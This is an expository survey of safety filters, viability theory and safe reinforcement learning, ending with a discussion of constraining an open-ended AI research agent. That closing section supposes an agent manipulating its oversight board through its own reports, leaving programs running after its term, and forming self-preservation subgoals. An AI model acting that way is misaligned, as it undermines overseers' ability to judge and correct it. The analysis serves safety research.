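Two barrier conditions that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together. If a car has a wall in front and a lorry close behind, one condition may require more braking than the other permits. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study when safety conditions and actuator limits leave the quadratic program without a solution. For linear systems with linear safety limits, they provide tests that can certify in advance that a solution will always exist in a given region.

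A filter can also keep an agent safe but stop it from finishing its task. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal directly behind a round pillar. At the pillar's surface, the filter removes the part of the proposed velocity that points into the pillar. The proposed velocity has no sideways part, so the robot stops. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and unbounded trajectories.

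### Intervening at the edge or earlier

*Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies filters to human racing drivers, distinguishes filters by how they intervene. A *switching* filter passes every action until the next state would be too close to the edge of the kernel, then switches to a backup policy. An *optimisation* filter solves an optimisation problem like the one above and can make small corrections earlier.

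A switching filter intervenes as rarely as possible, but it does so abruptly. If a driver keeps trying to coast, the filter alternates between no braking and full braking near the edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues warn of this chattering in controllers that act only on the boundary, and Rao and colleagues describe the same jitter when a task policy persistently tries to leave the safe set. Rao and colleagues instead train the task and safety together.

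*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) converts one type of filter into the other. The method starts from a convex set in which the system can stay and calculates the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state. This factor is one half for a state halfway from the centre to the edge, and one for a state on the edge. A barrier built from this factor has a single setting for how early the filter intervenes.

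Early intervention rules out some safe actions. At 12 metres from the wall, the cart in the table can safely coast for another 3 metres, but with α = 1 the filter already makes it brake at half strength. Experiments with learned filters show that whether gradual or abrupt correction harms task performance more depends on the agent whose actions are filtered.

### Filters that learn from camera images

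Nobody can easily write down the state of an open bag of sweets, let alone its distance from spilling. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore built a filter that learns from images. It relies on a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change that list. For a robot arm handling the bag, they proceeded as follows:

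1. They recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which the arm grasped the bag without spilling and 150 in which it spilled.
2. They trained the world model on these recordings.
3. They labelled the images that showed a spill, and a classifier learned a margin that is negative for those images and positive for the others.
4. A reinforcement learning program learned the safety value and a backup policy inside the world model, using the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues.
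5. In use, the filter predicts the latent state after each proposed action. If its value is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

They first checked the method on a simulated car with a known exact solution. The learned value misclassified about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe. In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter cut the toppling rate from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In one run, the filter predicted at step 14 that the blocks would fall, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28.

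On the real arm, a policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and a new tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. These bags were stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect the world model mispredicted their motion.

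This is a switching filter. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) found that it often prevented spills by blocking the task, and replaced it with a gradual filter. Each action had to preserve a set share of the current safety value, for instance 85%. The filter sampled up to 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds and chose the acceptable one closest to the proposed action.

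This worked only after two changes to the training. A classifier's margin is nearly flat on both sides of the failure boundary and jumps at the boundary itself, so the safety value hardly distinguishes one action from another until just before failure. The first change was a penalty on steep slopes, which made the margin smoother. The second was to train the value on the task policy's actions as well as the backup policy's, because the filter has to evaluate both. The table gives the results of 60 trials per filter with the bag of sweets.

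| Filter | Spilled | Safe, but bag not lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual, without the smoother margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual, with the smoother margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm stalled instead. The gradual filter usually guided the arm to a safe grasp, but from one of the three starting positions the arm still stalled in 60% of trials. The paper attributes some failures to corrections that pushed the arm into situations the task policy hadn't learned to handle.

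Results are weaker when one filter is used for several robots. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained a shared switching filter for simulated two-armed robots whose planner did not account for an obstacle in their path.

| | Collisions | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Filter, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Filter, robot left out of training | 49.8% | 29.4% |

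When the Piper robot was left out, the filter raised its collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%. The discount factor, γ = 0.9, may account for part of the remaining risk. Because the filter acts 25 times a second, a collision one second ahead has only about 7% of the weight in the safety value.

### What the guarantee rests on once h is learned

The proof that h stays nonnegative requires a correct model of the dynamics and a control that meets the condition in every state of the safe set. A learned filter may satisfy neither requirement. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy say that their filter has no formal assurance because its encoder, predictions, failure classifier and safety value can all be wrong. Even a perfectly computed safety value would protect the robot only in the world as the model represents it. Wabersich and colleagues likewise give their guarantee only for the exact version of their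 filter, not for the faster learned approximation.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) accounts for the model's uncertainty in unfamiliar situations, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) adapts the safety analysis when predictions turn out wrong. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new constraint with an image of what the robot should avoid, so each constraint doesn't require training a new filter.

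*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses *conformal calibration* to obtain a statistical guarantee without trusting the learned value. The filter gives each action a danger score and refuses any action whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose an engineer has 99 unsafe actions that were not used in training and wants the filter to accept at most 5% of unsafe actions. The engineer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of their 99 scores. A new unsafe action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 5%.

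This works even for a poor classifier, although it has to refuse more safe actions. But the new unsafe actions must come from the same distribution as the 99, which the M&M's bags would not, and the backup policy must keep the system safe after each refusal. The 5% applies to a single unsafe proposal. If a planner makes 20 unsafe proposals in a run and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the filter is 64%.

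Calibration also can't separate states that the encoder has merged. If a safe and an unsafe state have the same latent state, the filter must treat an action the same way in both. Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe examples and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the unsafe example only by refusing all ten. The share of safe examples that fall in such mixed cells is therefore the smallest share this filter can refuse while accepting no unsafe example in the data.

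One study compared three ways to use safety labels: to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, to train the world model itself, or to train a separate encoder beside it. In a navigation task, the separate encoder had the smallest share of safe examples in mixed cells, which contain both safe and unsafe examples. At the same calibrated error rate, its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. A separate encoder can recover details that the world model discarded, provided the sensors recorded them.

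## Safe reinforcement learning: cost limits compared with never leaving

A safety filter corrects an agent from outside. Much research on safe reinforcement learning instead builds the requirement into what the agent learns. The agent receives a reward for its task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, such as 1 for each second that a delivery robot spends in a bicycle lane. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit ℓ:

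maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ ℓ,

where J_r(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π and J_c(π) its expected discounted cost.

The usual solution is the *Lagrangian method*, which puts a price λ on cost and looks for

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − ℓ) ].

In practice, the agent learns to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost, while the training program keeps adjusting the price:

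λ ← max{ 0, λ + step size × (measured cost − ℓ) }.

If the limit is 5 and the robot's recent runs have an average cost of 8, a step size of 0.1 raises the penalty weight by 0.3. An average cost of 2 would lower it by the same amount. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the weight in advance. But the weight usually starts low and rises only while the agent exceeds the limit, so the method enforces the limit on the finished policy at best, not during training.

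### What an average permits

Suppose each of the robot's runs lasts 1,000 seconds, and the limit is an average of 1 second in the bicycle lane per run.

| Policy | Average cost per run | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One second in the lane in every run | 1 | 100% |
| The whole run in the lane, but only in 1 run out of 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Never in the lane | 0 | 0% |

All three policies meet the limit, including the one with a disastrous run, because its 999 clean runs offset that run. If the designer instead allows at most a 1% chance of any violation, the policy that makes brief visits in every run fails, but the one with the rare disaster still passes. Only the third policy satisfies a constraint that must hold on every trajectory.

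Either a limit on average cost or a limit on the probability of a violation can be the stricter one. A policy that spent 5 out of 1,000 runs entirely in the lane would meet the 1% limit on violations but have an average cost of 5. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* argues that limits on expected cost are not enough for tasks such as collision avoidance, where one violation can be catastrophic.

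Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of failure. They state that no additive cost can express such a limit, but one can if the state records whether a violation has already happened. If the robot's first violation has a cost of 1 and later ones have a cost of 0, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of a violation.

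Discounting loosens a cost limit further. With γ = 0.99, a crash with cost 1 at step 459 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted total, so a robot that is certain to crash at that step still meets a limit of 0.01.

When the cost limit is exactly zero and costs can't be negative, the CMDP agrees with the requirement never to leave the constraint set, because an expected cost of zero then means that the probability of a violation is also zero.

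### Two states and a penalty of 10

Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show why a penalty can't replace a limit above zero. An agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for no reward or take a risky action. The risky action moves it to a failure state on the next step, and it receives a reward of 1 there before the process ends.

Let θ be the probability of the risky action, and let the discount factor γ be 0.1. The reward and the failure both come one step later, so the expected reward and the discounted risk both equal 0.1θ. If the discounted risk may be at most 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1.

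Now replace the limit with a penalty p, which the agent pays one step after it reaches the failure state. Two steps of delay multiply the penalty by 0.01, so the agent's total is

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

If the penalty p is below 10, the agent does best by always taking the risky action, and if p is above 10, by never taking it. At exactly 10, the total is zero whatever the probability of taking the risky action, so the intended policy is among the best ones, but so is one that is certain to fail. Raising the risk limit from 0.01 to 0.05 changes the intended probability of taking the risky action from 0.1 to 0.5 but leaves the matching penalty at 10.

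In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier moves above and below the value at which taking the risk and avoiding it are equally good. An agent that always picks the better action therefore switches between taking the risk every time and never taking it. Its behavior, averaged over training, can meet the limit even if its final policy doesn't. Massiani and colleagues note that algorithms of this kind typically rely on the assumption that the policy they find meets the limit, so an engineer has to check this separately.

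The calculation assumes the agent chooses only once. If it chooses again at every step while it stays in the safe state, the limit allows a probability of 1/11 per step, and the tie at a penalty of 10 remains. That agent is certain to fail eventually and has less than a 1% chance of lasting 50 steps. It still meets a "risk limit" of 0.01 because discounting gives almost no weight to its later failures.

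When the cost limit is zero, the tie is not a problem, because under the conditions given earlier a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe.

### Capping the task value with a safety critic

In October 2026, Rao and colleagues proposed a way to pursue a task and the stricter requirement of never leaving the safe region with a single value function. Their agent learns two quantities for each state s and action a. The *safety critic*, Y(s, a), is the discounted worst margin that will follow if the agent takes the action and then keeps to its current policy. The *joint value*, Q(s, a), is the task value with a cap that depends on the safety critic. Without random effects or disturbances, the rule is

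Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, K g(s) } + γ min{ r + V(s′), K Y(s, a) }.

Here r is the reward, g(s) is the current margin, V(s′) is the joint value of the best action in the next state, and K is a positive number that converts margins into units of reward. The full version also includes an opponent that picks the most harmful disturbance after seeing the agent's action.

If the margins are large, neither cap applies and the two terms add up to r + γV(s′), as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A cap matters when an action leads to failure. If the worst margin is −0.8, γ is 0.9, K is 1,000 and rewards are at most 1, the action's value can't exceed about −720, however much reward is available outside the safe region.

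The two quantities depend on each other, because the joint value determines the policy and the safety critic evaluates that policy. This can make learning unstable. If two actions have joint values of 5.00 and 4.99, a tiny update can reverse their order and send the agent somewhere else, and the safety critic may then have to change from 2 to −3. Each update rule is a contraction while the other quantity stays fixed, but Rao and colleagues can't show that the combined rule is a contraction.

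They therefore let the safety critic learn much faster than the joint value, so that it has almost finished evaluating one policy before the policy changes. They describe the learning process with a differential inclusion because ties between actions still allow several policies at once. Aubin used the same mathematics for systems with several possible velocities.

For a finite number of states and actions, they prove two results:

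- If the joint values are already close to a set of values that ranks every viable action above every other action, they move closer to that set, and the resulting policy never leaves the viability kernel.
- If K is also large enough, the values converge to those of the best policy that stays in the kernel.

The results don't cover learning from an arbitrary start. They also assume that the safety critic is clearly negative for every action that leaves the kernel, and Rao and colleagues explain that they can't derive this assumption from their other conditions. It can fail if the discount factor is too low, because the critic uses the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, which can give a doomed state a positive value. The proof also requires the ratio of the safety critic's learning speed to that of the joint value to grow without limit, but in their experiments with neural networks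 the critic learns only twice as fast.

### Comparing rewards with distances

The cap compares a sum of rewards with a distance, so the result can depend on the unit of distance. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent must settle permanently in one of two safe places. One is 2 metres from the edge and gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the other is 3 metres from the edge and gives 0.3. With K = 1, the rule gives these values.

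| Unit of distance | 2 metres away, pays 0.5 | 3 metres away, pays 0.3 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 1.85 | 2.73 | 3 metres away |
| Feet | 5 | 3 | 2 metres away |

If distance is measured in metres, the cap cuts off most of the reward, so the agent gives up reward for distance it doesn't need. If it is measured in feet, the margins are 6.6 and 9.8, the cap never applies, and the agent picks the place with the higher reward.

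A large K removes the problem. Rao and colleagues prove that

K* = (2 − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ)δ)

is enough, where R_max is the highest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value that any policy in their safe set has at any state in the kernel. If R_max is 1 and δ is 2 metres, K* is 5.5 for γ = 0.9 and 50.5 for γ = 0.99. However, the braking cart has a safety value of zero everywhere on the edge of its kernel, so δ is zero and no finite K meets the condition. For such systems, they show that the loss of reward vanishes as K grows, if demanding a slightly larger margin costs only slightly more reward.

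The test used a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within 1 unit of the centre. The reward draws it towards 1.2, outside the limit. The problem has 60,379 states, few enough to calculate every value without a neural network. The point stayed in the safe region under every method, but the methods earned different rewards.

| Method | Average shortfall from the best safe policy |
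|---|---|
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.54 |
| Joint value, K = 5,000 | 1.11 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.61 |
| Viable action with the highest unconstrained task value | 0.30 |
| Switching filter | 0.45 |

At K = 10,000, the joint value does worse than ruling out the actions that aren't viable. The figure of 20,000 depends on the unit of distance. If the program recorded positions in hundredths of a unit, K = 200 would have the same effect.

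### Results on walking robots

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues used neural networks and compared their method with a switching filter and several CMDP methods. They ran 11 simulated tasks, mostly with legged robots, while an opponent pushed the robot's body. Each entry below gives the reward, then the number of time steps with a violation per test, both averaged over five training runs with 300 tests each. The last two columns show results for two standard learning algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), each combined with a Lagrangian penalty.

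| Task | Joint value | Switching filter | PPO with price | SAC with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0 | 973 / 0 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 | 506 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0 |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 1,783 / 0 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 153 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

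The joint method had the highest reward on 6 of the 11 tasks and never averaged more than 0.03 violations. Its reward was higher than the filter's on every task except the pendulum, where the two were nearly the same. Another CMDP method, which moves each new policy back towards the cost limit, trained a four-legged robot to walk backwards.

The half-cheetah averaged 153 violations per test, but the spread between the five training runs implies that one run produced almost all of them.

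All the CMDP methods had a cost limit of zero, which in principle forbids violations, so their failures come from the learning process rather than from a limit that allows some violations. Because the measured cost can never fall below zero, the Lagrangian update can raise the multiplier but never lower it.

The comparison favours the joint method in one respect, because Rao and colleagues chose K separately for each task, as the largest value that caused no violations or instability. The low violation counts partly reflect that choice. When they varied K from 200 to 2,000, rewards generally rose with K, but training on the walker became unstable at high values.

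### Learning about an edge without crossing it

Rao and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers the policy derived from the learned values. Keeping the agent safe throughout training would also require a safe start and a safe way to explore.

Exploration is a separate problem because the agent has to estimate a boundary that it must not cross. Suppose the braking cart doesn't know how strong its brake is. It can't find the edge of its kernel by trying different distances at 6 metres per second, because a failed attempt would hit the wall. But it can brake from 3 metres per second with plenty of room. If it stops after 2.25 metres, it can work out that the brake slows it by 2 metres per second each second, and predict that it needs 9 metres to stop from 6 metres per second.

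The prediction depends on the brake working equally well at both speeds. If the brake fades at higher speeds, a cart that relies on the prediction will crash. An agent can't use data from safe states to predict what happens in untested ones unless it assumes some connection between them, so every method of safe exploration needs such an assumption.

### Staying where the model is reliable

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, from April 2026, assumes that a learned model is accurate wherever several versions of it agree. Seven neural networks predict the next state, and the method measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. It then repeats the following steps:

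1. Train the networks on all the data collected so far.
2. Train a safety filter on simulated trajectories from the model, counting entry into an uncertain region as a failure.
3. Train the task policy behind this filter, both in the model and in the real environment.
4. Add the new data, which enlarges the region where the model is certain and lets the next filter permit more.

The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in the region that is both safe and certain, and −100 when it leaves. Its learned value therefore gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure. A value of 90 out of a possible 100 implies an average of at least 298 steps before failure, if the model and the value are both accurate.

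The method works only if the failure states are known, and its filter formula assumes that the control enters the dynamics linearly. It also needs 30,000 steps of data for a cart balancing a pole, and 4,000,000 for a two-legged walker, before safe learning can begin. The experimenters collected these data without safety constraints, using controllers that could already keep the systems upright and replacing every second action with a random one. For the walker, the controller was a partly trained reinforcement learning agent.

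The cart had to reach a goal close to the end of its track without dropping the pole. The method failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than every method it was compared with, including PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. But the counts exclude failures during initial data collection for all methods.

A check on the cart supports the central assumption. In two slices through the state space, every tested state-action pair in the certain region had a one-step prediction error below 0.01. The walker's performance stopped improving early, which the paper takes as a sign that the certain region is hard to enlarge in systems with many variables. A comparison method with no safety mechanism got more reward on both tasks.

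### A barrier estimated from past transitions

The method that Majumdar and colleagues published in May 2026 accepts some failures and tries to bound their probability. It learns a function B that is never negative and, unlike the barrier functions described earlier, is high where the agent is in danger. B is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state, and its expected value rises by at most c per step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

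(η + cT)/ν.

The probability that the agent becomes unsafe within T steps is at most (η + cT)/ν. The proof holds B constant from the first time the agent becomes unsafe. The expected value of B after T steps is then at most η + cT, and B is at least ν in every run that became unsafe. If the share of unsafe runs exceeded the bound, those runs alone would push the average above η + cT. With η = 0.1, ν = 1 and c = 0.0005, the bound is 20% for 200 steps and 60% for 1,000. It reaches 100% at 1,800 steps, so it gives no guarantee from then on.

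The agent doesn't know the dynamics, so it can't calculate the expected rise directly. Instead, it uses a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two situations are (unrelated to the viability kernel). It estimates the expected next value of B as a weighted combination of the values that followed past transitions, with weights based on their similarity to the present state and action. It then adds an allowance for estimation error, and collecting four times as much data halves the bound on this error. When an action looks unsafe, the agent fits a simple linear model to recent transitions and replaces the action with the closest one whose predicted next state has an acceptable B.

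This guarantee requires independent samples and true dynamics that belong to a family of functions suited to the chosen kernel. Majumdar and colleagues draw samples at random from the agent's past experience, which doesn't by itself make consecutive steps independent. The bound also requires a c that is large enough for every state, but their printed formula takes the minimum over states instead of the maximum. If the program follows that formula, the reported probabilities could be too optimistic.

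The table gives the results for each task, with costs measured in separate tests after training.

| Task | Violations in training | Point in training by which 90% of them had occurred | Reported lower bound on the probability of staying safe | Average test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 82% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Mountain car | 342 | 82% | 57% | 18.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 7% | 97% | 0 |
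| Hopper | 5,250 | 69% | 96% | 0 |
| Walker | 7,289 | 27% | 92% | 0 |
| Ant | 105,113 | 53% | 73% | 0 |
| Humanoid | 923 | 21% | 87% | 0 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that violations become significantly less frequent later in training. This is true of the walker and the humanoid but hardly of the pendulum and the mountain car, where the share of violations in the first 90% of training was close to the 90% that a constant rate would produce. They don't report training violations for the Lagrangian methods they tested, so it is unclear whether their agent explores more safely. After training, their agent did well on the larger tasks. On the ant, it earned a reward of 5,820 with no test violations, while the best Lagrangian method earned 1,404 at an average cost of 50.

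The way the program learns B may explain some of the violations. It fits B to labels for whether each past state was unsafe at that moment. For the braking cart, B would then leave out speed, as the distance to the wall does, and its warning could come too late.

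## Defining the safe region for agents with open-ended goals

The systems so far had obvious failures, such as the cart hitting the wall, the pole falling over, or the sweets spilling. A designer could write the constraint set in one line, and the hard part was computing or learning the kernel. An agent with an open-ended goal has no comparably obvious failure from which to define the constraint set.

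Suppose a laboratory tells a software agent to run a research project for a year. The agent has to look for proteins that calm an overactive immune response. It has a budget of €200,000, and it can write and run programs, send email, order laboratory work, hire contractors and start other agents. The laboratory wants to use viability to keep it safe, and its argument needs five premises:

1. The laboratory knows which variables matter for safety.
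2. It can write down which values of those variables are acceptable.
3. It knows what the agent can do and what each action leads to.
4. From the starting state, some useful course of action stays within the limits for as long as necessary.
5. Staying within the limits is all that safety requires.

If all five hold, the argument works, because a filter could find the kernel and block every action that isn't viable. They are nearly trivial for the cart, but each is doubtful for the research agent.

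### Variables that appear along the way

The laboratory starts with a sensible list of variables: money spent, computing time used, patient records stored, and samples shipped. In March the agent needs contractors, so it writes a program to screen applicants. The list doesn't include whether the program treats applicants fairly, because in January there were no applicants. The hiring subgoal added a new variable, and new tools do the same. A credit account makes debt possible, and a cloud account lets the agent leave programs running unwatched.

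The usual definition of the kernel assumes a fixed set of variables. McShaffrey and Beer sketch an extension for cell division, which they treat as a jump into a space with more dimensions. Starting a new agent could be modelled the same way. But to judge whether a state before the jump is safe, a designer still has to know which jumps are possible and which limits apply after them.

A variable may also be missing from the state because it describes the past. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same recipient within half an hour, where any transfer of $5,000 or more needs a second approval. A check of each transfer on its own passes all five, although they total $24,000. Adding the running total to the state fixes this, much as adding the speed did for the cart, but someone must first think of split payments.

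The best reply is that the list doesn't have to name every harm if it covers every route by which the agent can cause one. A program affects the world only through its tools, and the laboratory can list those. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call of a language-model agent against a written policy. If a call breaks the policy, it looks for an edited version that keeps the user's intent, and proves that the policy allows the edited call. For example, if the policy forbids sending patient records outside the laboratory, the edit might remove an attachment. The laboratory could also keep every new tool locked until someone has reviewed which variables it adds.

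This works well for narrow tools but badly for email, which is a single entry on the list of tools even though it can carry a bribe, a threat or a flawed protocol.

### Writing down the limits

Heylighen distinguishes absolute values, which forbid or require something in every case, from relative values, which only make an option better or worse. Only absolute values resemble a constraint set, and he thinks they are a small minority. He also argues that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on, and so can't write them down. For example, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and didn't think to exclude his food.

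Some limits are impossible to state because nobody knows the relevant facts yet. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless by everything known at the time. Later a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related binding interaction, and the same capability could now do harm. The research agent could run into this problem. If its limit is "produce nothing dangerous", it broke the limit when it did the work, though nobody could have known then. Changing the limit to "produce nothing that current knowledge shows to be dangerous" would mean the agent never broke it, but would not reduce the danger.

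Großmann prefers to judge a system against targets fixed in advance, as negligence law does, because otherwise people could call almost any bad outcome a violation afterwards. That seems right for assigning blame. But when the aim is to prevent harm, a constraint set fixed in advance covers only foreseeable harm, and so does any guarantee built on it.

The limits can also change. Suppose that in September the laboratory's ethics board cuts the time for which the agent may keep patient records from a year to a month. An agent that keeps all its records in one place can delete the old ones, but one that has shared them with twelve partners can't, even though both complied with every rule in August. So it isn't enough for a state to be in the kernel of today's rules. The laboratory can treat a rule change as a disturbance, like the gust that pushed the cart, and count a state as safe only if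 the agent could still comply with any rule the board might adopt. This favours actions that the agent can undo. It also requires a list of possible changes, because no state is safe if the board might adopt any rule at all.

The agent may influence how the limits move. Großmann uses the term *performative target shift* for cases in which a system's actions change the preferences by which people later judge it. If the board learns about the project only from the agent's monthly reports, the agent can meet the limit "the board approves" by changing the board's mind. Giving the board other sources of information weakens this influence but doesn't remove it.

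Two limits can also conflict, even if each is reasonable. Suppose the agent has €10,000 left at the start of August and the sample freezers cost €2,500 a month. It can stay out of debt until the end of December by switching the freezers off, and it can keep the samples frozen by borrowing. It can't do both, because the money runs out after four months. In symbols,

Viab(K₁ ∩ K₂) ⊆ Viab(K₁) ∩ Viab(K₂),

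and the set on the left can be much smaller. A filter that checks the limits one at a time would find nothing wrong in August, when the agent is already certain to break one of them.

A larger budget would solve that conflict, but not one between a patient who wants a record deleted and a journal that wants it kept. Großmann cites Eckersley, who used impossibility results about collective choice to argue that no single objective satisfies every reasonable demand. The laboratory can still rank its limits and give up the lowest-ranked one first, but viability theory doesn't supply the ranking.

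### Predicting what an action leads to

No one has equations for how journals, contractors or the market in laboratory supplies behave, and some of the obstacles would remain even with complete data. Großmann cites Agarwal's proof that checking a nontrivial alignment property over all possible inputs is undecidable for systems able to run arbitrary programs, so no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues proved a similar result for deciding whether a running system's next action will cause harm.

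These results weaken the argument less than they seem to, because a filter can refuse any action that it can't prove safe. If its model of the world is correct, such a filter never allows a harmful action, and undecidability only means that it will also refuse some harmless ones. Großmann accepts that success is still possible in restricted settings despite worst-case results. The laboratory can create such a setting by running the agent's programs without network access, capping each order at €500 and requiring approval between stages. Each restriction makes the third premise easier to defend, but it makes the fourth harder to defend because it also removes actions that the research may need.

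The model must still be correct, and the agent's own actions can make it worse. Großmann describes a study by Ensign and colleagues of software that decides where police patrol. More patrols in an area lead to more recorded crime there, which leads the software to send still more patrols. The research agent could repeat this pattern if it mainly audits contractors it has already found problems with. Its records would then show problems with those contractors, and the rest would look safe because nobody had checked them.

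### A year, forever and the stop switch

An agent that takes 200 actions a day takes 73,000 in a year. For a 99% chance of no violation in that year, the risk per action must be below about one in 7 million, assuming the risks are independent. If a thousand laboratories use such an agent and want the same assurance for all of them together, the risk per action must be below about one in 7 billion. Großmann makes the general point that a rare failure stops being rare when a system runs millions of times. With no time limit, any fixed nonzero risk per action makes the kernel empty.

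A one-year limit avoids the empty kernel but creates a problem at the end of the year. The agent could pay for the freezers only until midnight on 31 December and leave its programs running. It would meet every limit for the year, but the samples would thaw on 1 January. The laboratory can prevent this by requiring the year to end in a state that people can take over, with the programs stopped, the contracts settled and the freezers paid for. The safe set is then a capture basin whose target is the set of acceptable handover states. Whoever takes over decides what happens next, so the agent's task no longer has to be safe forever.

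Marín and Chaudhary get a nonempty kernel in another way, by putting an automatic controller above the agent. The controller can tighten the agent's thresholds, leave them alone or stop the agent, but can never loosen them. They prove that the kernel is never empty by counting stopped states as part of the safe region and having the controller stop the agent whenever it reaches the edge. This makes the result true by construction, and they call the theorem deliberately weak. They assume but do not prove the more useful result that the agent can stay within its original limits without being stopped, which requires the tightening to keep up with the drift in the agent's behaviour.

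Under the rule against loosening, if the controller tightens a threshold because of a false alarm in February, it can't reverse the change. Either a person has to reverse it, or the system has to relearn the threshold slowly from evidence. Without such corrections, the agent will be able to do less in December than in January, even if it has done nothing wrong.

The theorem also doesn't show that stopping is harmless. If the research agent stops in July, nobody pays for the freezers in August. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) points out that refusing to act can itself cause harm, for instance when an agent steering a car towards an obstacle refuses to keep steering.

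However, the laboratory can make stopping safe in advance by prepaying for the freezers and naming someone who will take over within a day. It then restricts the agent to states from which this procedure works. Like the set built from a cart's backup manoeuvre, this set is smaller than the full kernel but far easier to check. The agent can still do real work, as long as it never starts anything that a person couldn't safely take over or abandon. For a project of limited length, this is a good answer to the fourth premise.

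### Whose viability counts

Ashby could identify an animal's essential variables by looking at what kills it. For the research agent, it isn't clear whose survival should define the limits. They could protect the agent's own operation, the laboratory, or the people the project affects. If they protect only the agent's operation, staying viable has little to do with safety, because an agent could stay funded, online and within its permissions all year while its contractors work in dangerous conditions.

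Heylighen argues that an AI system has no viability of its own to protect. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself, while a language model produces answers for other people and would do nothing to restore its electricity if the supply failed. On this view, the limits have to come from people. The limits people write have not been tested the way an organism's have. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can harm it, and natural selection has removed animals whose warning signals were systematically wrong.

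Heylighen also concludes that AI systems have no motive for self-preservation, but this doesn't follow for an agent with a year-long task. He accepts that an AI system can form subgoals that serve the goal its user gave it, and keeping the server running is one of them.

Protecting people, organisations and other agents means dealing with several kernels at once, and these can depend on one another. McShaffrey and Beer study this with a model of two cells, each of which has a store of a molecule that it needs, M₁ for the first cell and M₂ for the second. A cell starves if its store falls below 0.1 and bursts if it rises above 10. While both are alive, the stores change at the rates

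M₁′ = 0.64a × M₁³/(64 + M₁³) − 0.05M₁

M₂′ = 0.48b × M₂³/(64 + M₂³) − 0.05M₂,

where a = M₂⁴/(256 + M₂⁴) and b = 1/(1 + (M₁/10)⁴). The first term in each equation is growth and the second is decay. The factors a and b, which are always below one, describe the effect of the other cell's waste. If a cell's partner dies, its factor becomes 1. A living partner therefore always slows a cell's growth.

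Together, the cells can settle at M₁ ≈ 7.2 and M₂ ≈ 4.7 and live indefinitely. The table shows what happens if one cell is removed after they settle.

| Cell removed | Survivor's store | What happens to the survivor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | The store grows to about 8.8 and stays there |
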